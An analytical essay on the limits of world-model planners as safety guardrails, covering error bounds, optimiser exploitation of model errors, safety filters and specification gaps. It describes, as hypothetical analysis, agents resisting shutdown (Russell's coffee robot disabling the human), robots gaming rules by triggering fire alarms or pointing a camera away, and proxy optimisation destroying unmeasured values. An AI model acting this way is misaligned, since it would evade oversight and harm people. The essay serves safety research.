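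How the model describes the set can also make the planner too cautious. Suppose the lights at a crossing let cars through from the north or from the east, but never from both at once. A model that lists the possible positions of cars in each stream separately has to allow for cars coming from both directions at the same time. A robot waiting for a gap might then never cross, even though the lights create one every minute.

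A model that always predicts that anything could happen is the extreme case of a valid over-approximation. Its predictions are never false, but a planner using it would approve no plans. Most of the work therefore goes into making the sets of predicted outcomes small while ensuring that they still contain the real outcome.

LeCun's design could perhaps supply such sets. A designer could take every outcome whose energy falls below some threshold and require all of them to be safe. But someone would have to show that the real outcome always falls below the threshold, which training on examples can't do. The claim that r(s, a) ∈ F(s, a) is easier to make true than exactness, but it still covers every state and action the planner may consider, so no finite number of tests can prove it. A bound is easier to justify when it comes from physics. For instance, no pedestrian runs at 20 m/s, and a model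 can use that limit without predicting where anyone will go.

### A planner inside the world it models

So far, the planner's world model has not included the planner itself. Demski and Garrabrant call agents of this kind dualistic, and contrast two characters to explain the term. Alexei, the dualistic agent, plays a video game that he can hold entirely in his head and can affect only through the controller. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, is smaller than it, and is made of the same material.

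Most theory is about Alexei. The standard example is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment it might be in. AIXI itself is not computable, so it is computationally more powerful than any environment it considers. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) tries to turn the usual complaints about AIXI as a model of embedded agents into theorems, mainly for a variant that predicts its own actions along with its observations.

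No planner can distinguish every possible state of a world that contains it, because its memory has fewer possible states than the world does. Suppose specifying the world's state takes n bits and the planner's memory, which is part of that world, has m bits, with m smaller than n. The world then has 2ⁿ possible states and the memory has only 2ᵐ, so at least one memory state must represent 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ or more world states. If some of those are safe and others are not, the shared-representation argument applies.

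But this doesn't rule out a short and correct description of the laws of physics, or an exact model of part of the world, such as a kitchen floor. Premise 1 covers only the states and actions the planner may consider, and in the kitchen those can fit in a very small memory.

#### Predicting one's own choice

A planner that models the whole world would also have to model its own decisions, and Demski and Garrabrant show how this can go wrong. In their example, a program can take either $5 or $10, and its designer wants it to take the larger sum. The program first searches for a proof of what it would receive in each case. If it finds a proof that it would receive more by taking the $5, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

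By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a program that searches long enough for proofs will prove that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing, so it takes the $5. The proof contains no mistake. Its conclusion is true because the program never takes the $10, and in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false.

The same trick would be dangerous in a guardrail. "If the cart accelerates, nobody gets hurt" is true in this sense for any cart that doesn't accelerate. A model could therefore be right about everything that happens and still be useless for comparing actions. LeCun's planner avoids this problem because it treats the action as a free input to f and doesn't predict which action it will choose. But premise 1 still requires f to be right about actions the system never takes, and we can't check those predictions directly by observation.

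#### Being predicted by others

Other people's predictions are harder to keep out of the model. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of an unfinished road. The construction team will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong, turning right if the map shows a left turn and vice versa, so no definite map can be correct.

A world model that gives only probabilities can be exact. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses a *reflective oracle*. Given a program and a number p, the oracle returns 1 if the program outputs 1 with probability above p, and 0 if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. The program may itself consult the oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the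 oracle gives each answer with equal probability, the program outputs each number half the time, which is the case where the oracle is allowed to answer at random. This avoids a contradiction only because the prediction is a probability rather than a definite output.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015, and the 2016 paper applied them to an older problem from game theory. A player who learns about opponents from experience needs to give some probability to their true strategies from the start, which game theorists call having a *grain of truth*. This is difficult because the best response to a set of strategies often lies outside the set. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, some strategies cooperate until a fixed step, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. The best response to uncertainty over all such strategies is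 also one of them, but this is no longer true if we add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

Leike and colleagues (2016) constructed a set that contains every computable strategy and also the best responses to beliefs about the set. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) is a longer version of that paper, whose co-authors include Leike and Taylor. Wyeth and colleagues say that the 2016 paper did not fully prove the original form of the result, in which players know the game they are repeating, and they supply a proof. They also use the method to build an agent that has consistent but uncertain beliefs about its own future behaviour.

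So the general objection that agents cannot have accurate beliefs about one another is wrong. The result is still a long way from premise 1:

- The players learn to predict each other eventually, and a guardrail has to work in the meantime.
- They don't usually learn what would have happened after moves they never made, which a planner needs to know when it compares actions.
- If the game is unknown, a player who avoids dangerous moves may never learn enough. The method that does learn, Thompson sampling, draws a hypothesis at random from the player's beliefs, acts on it for a while and then draws again. That may mean trying something irreversible.
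- No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. A program can produce answers that converge on the right ones, but it can't tell how close it has come.
- All the players have to use the same oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what would justify this assumption.

Even a perfect version would supply only probabilities. Suppose a courier robot can leave by the front or back door, and a thief who knows its program waits at one of them. If the robot's choice were predictable, the thief would always wait at the door it uses. If the robot leaves, it does best by choosing a door at random, and it then meets the thief half the time. A constraint that it must never meet the thief therefore rules out both doors. Staying indoors satisfies the constraint whichever door the thief picks, and the planner can establish this without predicting the thief. Where such a safe option exists,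 the planner can avoid the problem of mutual prediction by using an over-approximation, which covers everything the other agent might do.

#### Questions no device can answer

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves that for any device that observes, predicts or remembers the world it is part of, there is a yes-or-no question it can't be sure of answering correctly. For a computer, one such question is whether the world will later be in one of the states that follow from the computer's display reading "no". If the display reads "yes", the world will not be in one of those states, and if it reads "no", it will, so either answer is wrong.

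Wolpert's result holds in a deterministic universe, for a computer of any power, even if the programmer has given the computer the correct answer in advance. It rules out a device that can answer every question about its own world, but it doesn't rule out answering the questions a planner needs to ask, because Wolpert also proves that for any one question, some possible device answers it correctly. He says the limits are often irrelevant in practice.

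They also limit prediction more than they limit safety. Suppose a saboteur has wired a trap to a robot's safety checker so that the trap springs exactly when the display reads "safe". Either reading will then be wrong, but a checker that always displays "unsafe" keeps the trap from springing.

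## What happens when the model is slightly wrong

Most learned world models predict a single next state instead of a set of states guaranteed to contain the real one, and that prediction is usually slightly wrong. How much this error matters depends on how fast it grows along a plan and on how the planner searches.

### How a small error grows

Suppose a one-step prediction is never off by more than ε, whatever the state and action:

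‖f(s, a) − r(s, a)‖ ≤ ε.

The error after several steps also depends on the model's *Lipschitz constant*, L, the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states under the same action. If L is 1.2, two states 1 centimetre apart lead to predictions at most 1.2 centimetres apart. Roughly, L is below 1 for a marble settling into a bowl, where different starting points lead to the same place, and above 1 for a marble near the top of a dome.

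Let eₖ be the distance between the predicted and real states after k steps of a plan, with e₀ = 0 because the system knows where it starts. Then

eₖ₊₁ = ‖f(ŝₖ, aₖ) − r(sₖ, aₖ)‖
≤ ‖f(ŝₖ, aₖ) − f(sₖ, aₖ)‖ + ‖f(sₖ, aₖ) − r(sₖ, aₖ)‖
≤ L eₖ + ε.

Each step multiplies the old error by at most L and adds at most ε. Starting from zero, this gives ε, then ε(1 + L), then ε(1 + L + L²), and in general

eₖ ≤ ε(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1),

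or kε if L is exactly 1. The table shows the bound for a one-step error of 1 centimetre.

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 cm | 5 cm | 7.4 cm |
| 10 | 6.5 cm | 10 cm | 26 cm |
| 20 | 8.8 cm | 20 cm | 1.9 m |
| 40 | 9.9 cm | 40 cm | 73 m |

With L = 0.9 the error never exceeds 10 centimetres, however long the plan, but with L = 1.2 the predictions are useless well before step 40. Errors often cancel in practice, so the actual error is usually smaller than the bound. But ε and L alone can't give a better bound, because if the real rule is s′ = Ls + a and the model always predicts ε too much, the error equals the bound at every step.

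Replanning helps because a system that reads its state correctly after each move starts again from zero error. The next state is then within ε of the prediction, so a margin of ε keeps it inside the allowed set. Premise 6 still depends on the later predictions, though. Suppose the cart's model assumes the brakes slow it at 2 m/s², when they actually slow it at 1.6. After one second of braking, the model is wrong by only 0.2 metres and 0.4 m/s. But if the planner lets the cart travel at 10 m/s until it is 25 metres from the wall, which is the stopping distance the model predicts, the cart hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s.

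### Why a search finds the errors

Developers usually measure a model's average error on test data. This is the wrong figure for a planner, because the planner picks the plans that look best rather than picking at random.

Suppose a planner considers 1,000 plans that are really unsafe, and the model wrongly passes each one with probability 0.001, independently. The chance that at least one passes is

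1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63 per cent.

Unsafe plans are often shortcuts, so the planner may choose one that passes because it has the lowest task cost. V-JEPA 2's planner tried 8,000 samples for each action, and if 8,000 plans were unsafe, the chance of at least one passing would be 99.97 per cent. These figures are too high because they assume independent errors, and similar plans tend to share errors. If all 1,000 plans were nearly identical, the chance would stay close to 0.1 per cent. A wider search is more likely to find a good plan, but it also raises the chance that an unsafe one passes.

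Choosing the plan with the best prediction also introduces a bias, even when the predictions are right on average. Suppose 1,000 plans would all take a robot's arm past a vase with 2 centimetres to spare, and the model's errors are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. If the planner picks the plan with the most predicted clearance, that prediction will average about 5.2 centimetres, which is 3.2 centimetres too high. In their survey, Wang and colleagues name both this tendency of optimisers to favour over-optimistic predictions and the accumulation of errors over imagined steps.

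A planner that samples plans finds the model's errors by chance, whereas one that follows the slope of the cost function can move straight towards them. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, describes this happening. Its method, meant to find long plans faster, treats a plan's intermediate states as guesses that the optimiser can adjust along with the actions. A penalty pushes each guessed state towards the model's prediction from the previous one.

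The optimiser exploited this freedom. From a state far from the goal, it could find a tiny change to the state that made the model predict reaching the goal in a single step, with the action set to zero. Similarly, a change to an image too small for people to notice can alter the label an image classifier gives it. *GRASP*, a set of conference slides by Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, explains that the states in the training data occupy a thin part of a space with very many dimensions, and that the model's predictions can change sharply just outside that part, which makes such misleading states "trivial to find".

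Their planner, GRASP, therefore ignores the slope with respect to states and uses only the slope with respect to actions. Actions have few dimensions, so training covers them more densely than states. In a simulated block-pushing task, plans of 40 steps succeeded 59.0 per cent of the time, compared with 46.6 per cent when the optimiser also used the state slopes. However, Psenka and colleagues measured success under the learned model, so a plan that reached the goal only in the model's predictions still counted as a success.

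LeCun's basic design lets the optimiser adjust only the actions, which leaves it less room to exploit errors in the model. But a 50-step plan in the block-pushing task still gives it 100 numbers to adjust.

In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025) try to fix the model rather than the search. They point out that training a model to predict the next state doesn't ensure that its gradients are well-behaved. They also train the model to predict correctly from states and actions shifted slightly in the direction that increases its prediction error. This made the planning objective smoother and the search more stable. It should also make misleading states harder for the planner to find, but it doesn't limit the worst remaining error.

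### Margins that keep the guarantee

If the error bound is correct, the planner can allow for the error. To keep a robot from passing the 1-metre mark, the designer requires the predicted position at step k to be at most 1 − eₖ, where eₖ is the error bound at that step in metres. The real position is at most eₖ further on, so it can't pass the mark. Engineers call this *constraint tightening*. It is a case of over-approximation in which the set of possible next states is a ball of radius ε around the prediction.

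With L = 0.9, the margin at step 20 is 9 centimetres. With L = 1.2 it is 1.9 metres, and a robot in an ordinary kitchen may have no feasible plan left. *Tube-based control* keeps the margin small by correcting deviations as they appear. Suppose the real position follows

s′ = 1.2s + a + w,

where w is an unpredictable error of at most 1 centimetre. The planner computes a path that ignores w. At each step, the controller measures how far the robot has strayed from that path and subtracts 0.7 times the distance from the planned action. The deviation d then follows

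d′ = 1.2d − 0.7d + w = 0.5d + w,

so it never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 centimetres. The robot stays in a tube 2 centimetres wide on each side of the planned path, and a 2-centimetre margin is enough at every step. The corrections can use up to 1.4 centimetres of movement per step, so the planner has to leave that much in reserve. They also depend on good measurements, which makes premise 2 more important.

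Both methods still make constraint violations impossible, provided that ε bounds the model's error for every state and action the planner may consider. Tests alone can't establish this for a neural network. If the engineer also knows how fast the network and the real system can change between test points, a dense enough grid of tests gives a bound. But a grid is practical only in a few dimensions, and one of the robot models described below represents each camera image with 98,304 numbers.

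### Margins that give a probability

A chance constraint allows a smaller margin by accepting some risk. If the error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, a margin of 3.1 centimetres limits the chance of hitting the vase to 0.1 per cent for a single plan chosen without regard to its error. But suppose the planner searches 1,000 plans that would really just touch the vase. Each has a 0.1 per cent chance of meeting the requirement for 3.1 centimetres of predicted clearance, so the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. The designer therefore needs to know how errors are distributed among the plans the search selects.

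*Conformal prediction* sets a margin from test runs without assuming a Gaussian or any other distribution. An engineer records the largest gap between prediction and reality in each of 99 runs, then uses the 95th smallest gap as the margin. If the next run comes from the same process, its gap is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is no larger than the margin is at least 95 per cent. With n test runs and an allowed failure rate of α, the engineer ranks the gaps from smallest to largest and uses the one in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

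The method is attractive for learned models because it treats the network as a black box. Its main drawbacks are:

- Small risks need a lot of data. There must be at least 1/α − 1 runs, so a failure rate of one in a million takes 999,999 of them.
- The probability is an average over situations. A 95 per cent guarantee is compatible with a margin that always works in the kitchen, where the robot spends 95 per cent of its runs, and never works in the garage.
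- The next run has to come from the same process as the test runs. If a human operator or a random program chose the actions in the tests, a planner that searches for attractive predictions is a different process.

The engineer can deal with the last problem by letting the planner choose the actions in the test runs. But changing the margin changes which plans the planner picks, so the old runs no longer represent its behavior. The engineer can set the margin first, keep it fixed, and then count violations in new runs. This gives a valid estimate for that planner on those tasks in those surroundings. A user who asks for something unusual takes the system outside the tested conditions, so the estimate gives no assurance against jailbreaking.

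### When does a learned representation match the world?

In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove a theorem about LeJEPA, a method for training a JEPA encoder. LeJEPA makes the representations of consecutive observations as similar as possible while keeping the distribution of representations Gaussian to prevent collapse.

Let s be the true state, a list of N numbers such as joint angles, and let E(s) be the representation that the encoder computes from the resulting image. The theorem assumes the following:

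- The N numbers vary independently of one another.
- Their distribution stays the same over time.
- The next value of each number is a function of its present value plus independent noise.
- Each number is Gaussian and follows s′ = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) η, where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how similar consecutive values are.

If training then reaches its optimum, E(s) = Qs, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The encoder has recovered the true state up to that rotation or reflection, however much the camera image distorts it. This works because nonlinear functions of a Gaussian variable are harder to predict than linear ones. If ρ is 0.9, a linear feature has a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive observations, a purely quadratic one 0.81 and a purely cubic one 0.73. Training for similarity therefore removes any nonlinearity. Klindt and colleagues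 also prove that, among worlds meeting the first three conditions, only a Gaussian one gives this guarantee. They checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, taking some standard results as given.

Another theorem shows that if E(s) = Qs exactly, the best plan in the representation is also the best plan in the true state, with the same cost, as long as rotating the state leaves the costs unchanged. Distance to a goal meets this condition if the goal picture goes through the same encoder, because rotations preserve distances. The rule "keep the first coordinate below 1" doesn't meet it, because the designer doesn't know which direction in the representation corresponds to the first coordinate. The designer could estimate the rotation from labelled examples and use it to translate the rule.

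The more serious gap is that the planning theorem assumes the effects of actions are known. Klindt and colleagues say the rule for how an action changes the representation "must still be learned". That rule is the world model f, so the theorem assumes premise 1 and does not prove it.

They also bound the damage when training falls short of the optimum. If δ measures the shortfall in similarity and w the departure from the target covariance, some rotation Q satisfies

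average of ‖E(s) − Qs‖² ≤ D + (w + D)², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)).

With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and w = 0.01, the bound is about 0.11, but it limits only the average. An average squared error of 0.01 could mean an error of 0.1 in every state, or an error of 10 in one state in 10,000 and none elsewhere. A margin of 0.1 would be enough in the first case. In the second, a planner might search out the bad state.

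In synthetic tests that matched the assumptions, a linear formula recovered more than 99.9 per cent of the variation in up to 2,048 hidden variables. A harder test used images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When the researchers drew the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution with high similarity between frames, the formula recovered 95 per cent of the variation. The remaining 5 per cent corresponds to a typical error of about 22 per cent of an angle's standard deviation, which is large for a guardrail that has to stop an arm at a precise place.

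They then trained the encoder on recordings of an arm that was already pursuing goals. The joint angles now explained at most half of the variation in the representation. Reading the angles back from the representation worked better, at about 80 per cent for each joint with the best spacing between frames. With consecutive frames, the second joint's angle could not be recovered at all. These recordings broke several assumptions at once, so the test doesn't show which one mattered most.

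In a planning test with 30 pairs of start and goal positions, paths planned with the encoder trained on Gaussian data were about as short as those planned with the true angles, while paths planned with the encoder trained on the recordings were longer. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting training data by something close to a random walk, which is easier in a simulator than around people. But a random walk with Gaussian positions seldom visits extremes, where a goal or a shortcut may lie. A Gaussian variable is more than five standard deviations from its average only about once in 1.7 million independent samples.

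LeCun and Balestriero also contributed to *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a platform for testing world models and planners that appeared within days of the theorem. The trade site Tech Times reported its results for a task in which an agent pushes an object to a target position. One model succeeded about 50.8 per cent of the time under normal conditions, about 12 per cent when the agent had a different colour, and about 6 per cent when the background did. Adding coloured squares as distractions made every model tested do worse. These are failures to finish a task, not safety violations, but a low prediction error with one background is clearly weak evidence of a low error with another.

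Prediction error was also a poor guide to which plans would work. According to Tech Times, the errors for successful and failed plans overlapped heavily, even under strong changes. An operator who stopped the system when prediction error rose would therefore miss many failures and interrupt many successes.

### Safety filters inside a learned model

A safety filter needs a model to determine which states the system can still recover from. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) computes the safety value inside a learned world model, so a robot can avoid harms that nobody knows how to write as equations, such as spilling sweets from a bag. People label images as safe or failed, and a classifier learns to recognise failure in the model's representation. The method then trains a value function and a fallback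 policy on the model's predictions, without further trials on the robot. When the value of the next predicted state is too low, the fallback policy takes over.

The researchers first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, because they could compute the exact answer there. The filter took images as input and wrongly classified 0.3 per cent of all states as safe. The learned fallback policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states where a perfect controller would always have avoided it. A version that used the true state avoided it from 246, so the policy kept most of its safety when it used images instead.

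In a second simulation, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. A policy trained with a penalty for knocking them over still did so in 18 of 50 runs. With the filter, the number fell to 10, and the robot completed the task in all the others. A competing filter estimated the risk of a violation and blocked actions above a threshold. It allowed 14 violations at one setting and 11 at a stricter one, where the robot failed to finish the task in 70 per cent of runs.

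For the test on a real arm, the researchers recorded 1,300 attempts to handle an open bag of Skittles, including 150 deliberate spills. They trained a bad policy using demonstrations in which they had secretly sealed the bag. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet, and the other involved about a quarter of the bag. The filter hardly interfered with a good policy.

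The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed to prevent spills with bags of M&Ms, which are stiffer and have a different weight. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder represented the new bags as similar objects, but the world model had not been trained on how they move. They say that the filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict, so it needs some unsafe data, and that it "currently lacks formal assurances". When the world model is random, the value function also averages over possible next states, so good outcomes can hide a small chance of a spill. They note that a designer could use the worst of several samples instead.

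*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) adds a check on the model's uncertainty. It treats an action as unsafe if predictions of the result disagree by more than a threshold, even when the predicted state looks safe. This is a practical version of LeCun's wish for systems that can predict how reliable their predictions are, and it makes sense for an unfamiliar bag. But predictions can agree and still be wrong, particularly if they all come from the same incomplete data.

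### A wall missing from the model

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, studies a model that is perfect except for one missing fact. He is interested in world models that a language model writes as short computer programs, which developers accept if they reproduce a sample of recorded runs. If a random run reveals some feature of the world with probability r, then N independent runs all miss it with probability

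(1 − r)ᴺ.

In his main experiment, a cart can move left to a small reward or right to a large one, but a wall blocks the way to the large one. He gave a planner a model that was exact except that it left out the wall. The table shows how the results depend on the wall's position.

| Wall position | Chance that a random run touches the wall | Chance that 40 runs all miss it | Average score of the misled planner |
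|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.7% | 0.00002% | 0.00001 |
| 5 | 8.0% | 3.6% | 0.00006 |
| 6 | 4.4% | 17% | 0.0004 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | 0.94 |

A planner with the true model scored 17.77 by going left, and random actions scored 0.53 on average. The misled planner hit the wall in every episode at every position. It then stayed there, making the same plan at each step because its model predicted that the cart would move on.

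Random tests are a poor guide here because they rarely reach the place the planner heads for. With the wall at position 10, about one random run in 400 touches it, but the planner touches it every time. Suppose an engineer uses 40 random runs to set a conformal margin with a nominal coverage of 97.5 per cent. There is a 91 per cent chance that none of those runs touches the wall. In that case the model predicts every run perfectly, so the margin is zero and the planner drives into the wall.

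More random tests reduce the risk only slowly. A separate acceptance test of another 40 runs lowers the chance of missing the wall from 91 to 83 per cent, and it takes about 1,900 runs to bring it down to 1 per cent. Aguilar Martín also proves that if all the runs miss the wall, no score based on the model's outputs at the sampled inputs can distinguish the true model from the one without the wall, whatever the learning method. Models trained on those runs might all predict that the cart can keep going, so checking for disagreement among them may not help.

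Smooth dynamics offer some protection against hidden errors. If the model and the real system both have a Lipschitz constant of at most L, and they differ by Δ at one point, their difference can shrink by at most 2L per unit of distance, so it stays above any smaller tolerance τ within a distance of (Δ − τ)/(2L) of that point. A large error therefore occupies a region that tests have a chance of hitting. This protection fails at a wall, where no finite L describes the real system. A cart that ends a step just short of the wall keeps its speed for the next step, while one that ends a millimetre further on loses it all. Even for smooth systems, Aguilar Martín could certify that his tests would reveal an error as large as the wall's only in a region containing 1.9 per cent of the states and actions that the misled planner queried in its model.

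He also had language models write the programs. On tasks with a simple barrier, OpenAI's GPT-5 models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts when the data included a collision. When it didn't, the resulting program passed the acceptance test and misled the planner. On tasks where the obstacle was a region in a plane, such as a disc, none of 156 attempts recovered the rule even though the data included contacts, and most of the programs used a straight boundary instead. Once a language model had the disc's shape and location, it inferred the missing number in all 20 cases. So a program can misrepresent an obstacle even when the data includes contacts with it.

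Aguilar Martín designed these tasks so that leaving out the obstacle would matter, and they don't measure how often real models omit something important. They do suggest that running the planner tests a model better than random runs do. The planner with the incomplete model hit the wall in every episode, so a single run would have exposed the omission that 40 random runs usually missed. The developer could then correct the model and rerun the planner until no new mistakes appeared. This works well in a simulator that contains the wall, or with a cart that can survive the collision. If the first collision would injure someone, the developer has to learn about the wall in some other way.

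## Whether the written constraint says what was meant

Premise 3 can fail even if the world model is exact. It requires every state in C, the set of states the written constraint allows, to be in S, the set of states free of the harm the designers wanted to prevent. The planner checks its predictions only against C. S exists in the designers' minds, so the planner's check can't reveal a difference between the two sets.

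### The coffee robot

In October 2019, LeCun and Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, argued on Facebook about whether a machine needs hostile drives to be dangerous. The Next Web (2019) covered the argument, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces it. Russell described a toy problem in which an agent earns a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the agent off along the way, and the agent has a button that switches off the human.

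Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human switches the agent off with probability p. Leaving the button alone has an expected value of 1 − p, and pressing it has a value of 1. Even if p is one in a million, a perfect optimiser presses the button to gain the extra millionth, because nothing in the objective penalises pressing it.

LeCun answered that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards, and that simple terms in the objective would easily prevent the behaviour. He said a car without brakes would kill people too, but nobody builds cars that way.

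LeCun is right about this toy problem. Under a hard constraint against pressing the button, the agent accepts 1 − p and leaves the human alone. But adding a constraint doesn't refute Russell's point that an innocent goal can produce harmful behaviour without any built-in wish to dominate. Russell's remaining worry, as Yoshua Bengio summed it up, is that there will always be some gap between the objective and what people want, and that a powerful enough system could exploit it.

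### Half a metre from people

Suppose the designers of a coffee robot give its planner an exact world model and, as a safeguard, a hard constraint to stay at least 0.5 metres from everyone. If someone is standing right in front of the coffee machine, the robot has to wait, which is what the designers wanted.

Suppose a fire breaks out while the robot is in a doorway, with people 0.6 metres away on both sides. It can't move either way without coming too close to someone, so it stays where it is and blocks the exit. On another day it puts a pan of boiling water down on the hall floor, because that is quicker than going to the kitchen, and drives off. Ten minutes later, when the robot is far away, a toddler trips over the pan.

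The robot obeyed the rule in both cases because the rule forbids too little. The designers can add rules about exits and hot liquids, but each new rule covers only a danger somebody has thought of.

The robot also can't always obey the half-metre rule. Suppose the robot's top speed is 1 m/s and a child runs towards it at 3 m/s. Even if the robot moves directly away, a child who starts 4.5 metres away reaches the half-metre limit in two seconds. Starting further apart only delays this, so premise 6 fails wherever a child might chase the robot.

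The designers could instead require the robot to be stationary whenever a person is within half a metre. If the robot brakes at 2 m/s², it takes half a second and 25 centimetres to stop from full speed, and in that time the child covers 1.5 metres. The robot therefore has to start braking when the child is 2.25 metres away, and slow down near any corner that could hide a child. The robot can keep this rule, but the rule allows it to stand still holding boiling water while the child runs into the robot. Relaxing the rule to satisfy premise 6 makes premise 3 harder to satisfy.

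A constraint can also forbid safe states, since premise 3 doesn't require C to contain all of them. A robot that must stay in a locked cupboard probably harms nobody. But the more the designers forbid, the fewer feasible plans remain, and the less coffee the robot can provide.

Instead of listing dangers, designers could write the rule they have in mind, that the robot must not harm anyone or touch anyone without consent. A program would then have to determine from the model's representation whether a predicted state involves harm or a lack of consent. Suppose a care robot lifts a patient's arm. The movement looks the same whether the patient agreed to it or refused an hour ago. A guardrail can use the refusal only if the representation records it and someone has found where it is recorded.

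Labelled examples can help, as they did for the filter that learned to recognise spilled sweets, but people agree much more readily about spilled sweets than about harm. If a classifier decides what counts as harm, premise 3 becomes a claim about the classifier's accuracy in every state the planner can reach.

### Why the best plan finds the gap

Gaps matter more because the planner looks for the lowest-cost allowed plan instead of picking one at random. That plan often lies on the boundary of what the rules allow. Suppose the task cost has a single low point, as it did on the track, and the constraint forbids it. The best allowed plan must then be on the boundary, because some small change to any other allowed plan would lower the cost and still be allowed.

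For example, suppose a person stands halfway between the robot and a coffee machine 4 metres away. The shortest route that keeps to the half-metre rule is 4.13 metres long and runs exactly along the limit for 25 centimetres. If the rule measures from the middle of the person's body, an outstretched arm reaches about 0.7 metres, so the robot may hit the arm. A limit of 0.7 metres would make the route 4.25 metres long. Because the designers set the limit 20 centimetres too low, the planner takes the robot 20 centimetres inside the arm's reach to shorten the route by 12 centimetres.

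If the person is right in front of the machine, waiting may not be the best plan either. A robot whose model can predict how people react to an alarm might set off the fire alarm to empty the room, so that it can get the coffee sooner while still keeping its distance from everyone.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give a general version of this argument. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the objective, or *proxy*, includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. They prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a better score.

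Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The last two attributes are hard to measure, so the proxy is just revenue plus engagement.

Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two at 7.

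| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy raises the true value at first, so a check halfway through would find an improvement. The true value then falls below where it started. In the last step, the system gives up all the remaining diversity and well-being to gain about 0.14 on the proxy.

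A constraint on one quantity can leave another unprotected. If the designers require diversity to be at least 5, the optimum has diversity at exactly 5, revenue and engagement at 6.12 each, and well-being still at zero, for a true value of 17.2. If they also require well-being to be at least 5, the true value rises to 20, the best possible.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be as large as you like, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough and that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or bad for people. But the argument relies on attributes competing for resources. Fetching one coffee uses very little that anyone cares about, so a robot with incomplete rules might do no harm for years.

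In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth gives everyday examples of proxies, such as counting steps when we care about health. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that Neth objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that leave something out. A proxy can include everything and still get the trade-offs wrong. If the recommender's proxy includes all four attributes but gives revenue ten times the weight of the others, revenue ends at 9.9 and the rest at about 1 each. The true value is then 12.8, which is worse than when the proxy ignored diversity and well-being. Hard floors avoid this problem because they don't depend on the weights.

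An exact world model can make a gap in the rules more dangerous. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that knows its environment but maximises a fixed score that only approximates what its designers want. They give conditions under which random or simple behaviour is safe but maximising the score is catastrophic, unless the designers provide an impractically large amount of information about their preferences. In one example, an agent maintains the software for an energy grid. An agent acting at random would struggle to get a single change accepted, so only a competent one could do serious damage.

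By the same reasoning, a planner that satisfies premise 1 but not premise 3 could be more dangerous than one that satisfies neither. Marklund and colleagues prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still gives valuable results. Their theorems apply to objectives that score outcomes, as LeCun's guardrails do. Designers can instead judge actions directly, for instance by training a system to imitate people, but such a system is less likely to find solutions people don't already know.

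### A safe reading and a safe world

The half-metre rule could mean that the robot is at least half a metre from everyone, or that its camera detects nobody closer than that. The two usually agree, but a plan can affect the camera as well as the robot's position.

Suppose the rule depends on what the camera detects, and a person is again standing halfway to the coffee machine. Going round the person adds 13 centimetres to the trip. If the robot points its camera at the ceiling, it can drive straight into the person. Its world model correctly predicts that the camera will detect nobody, so the plan satisfies the rule.

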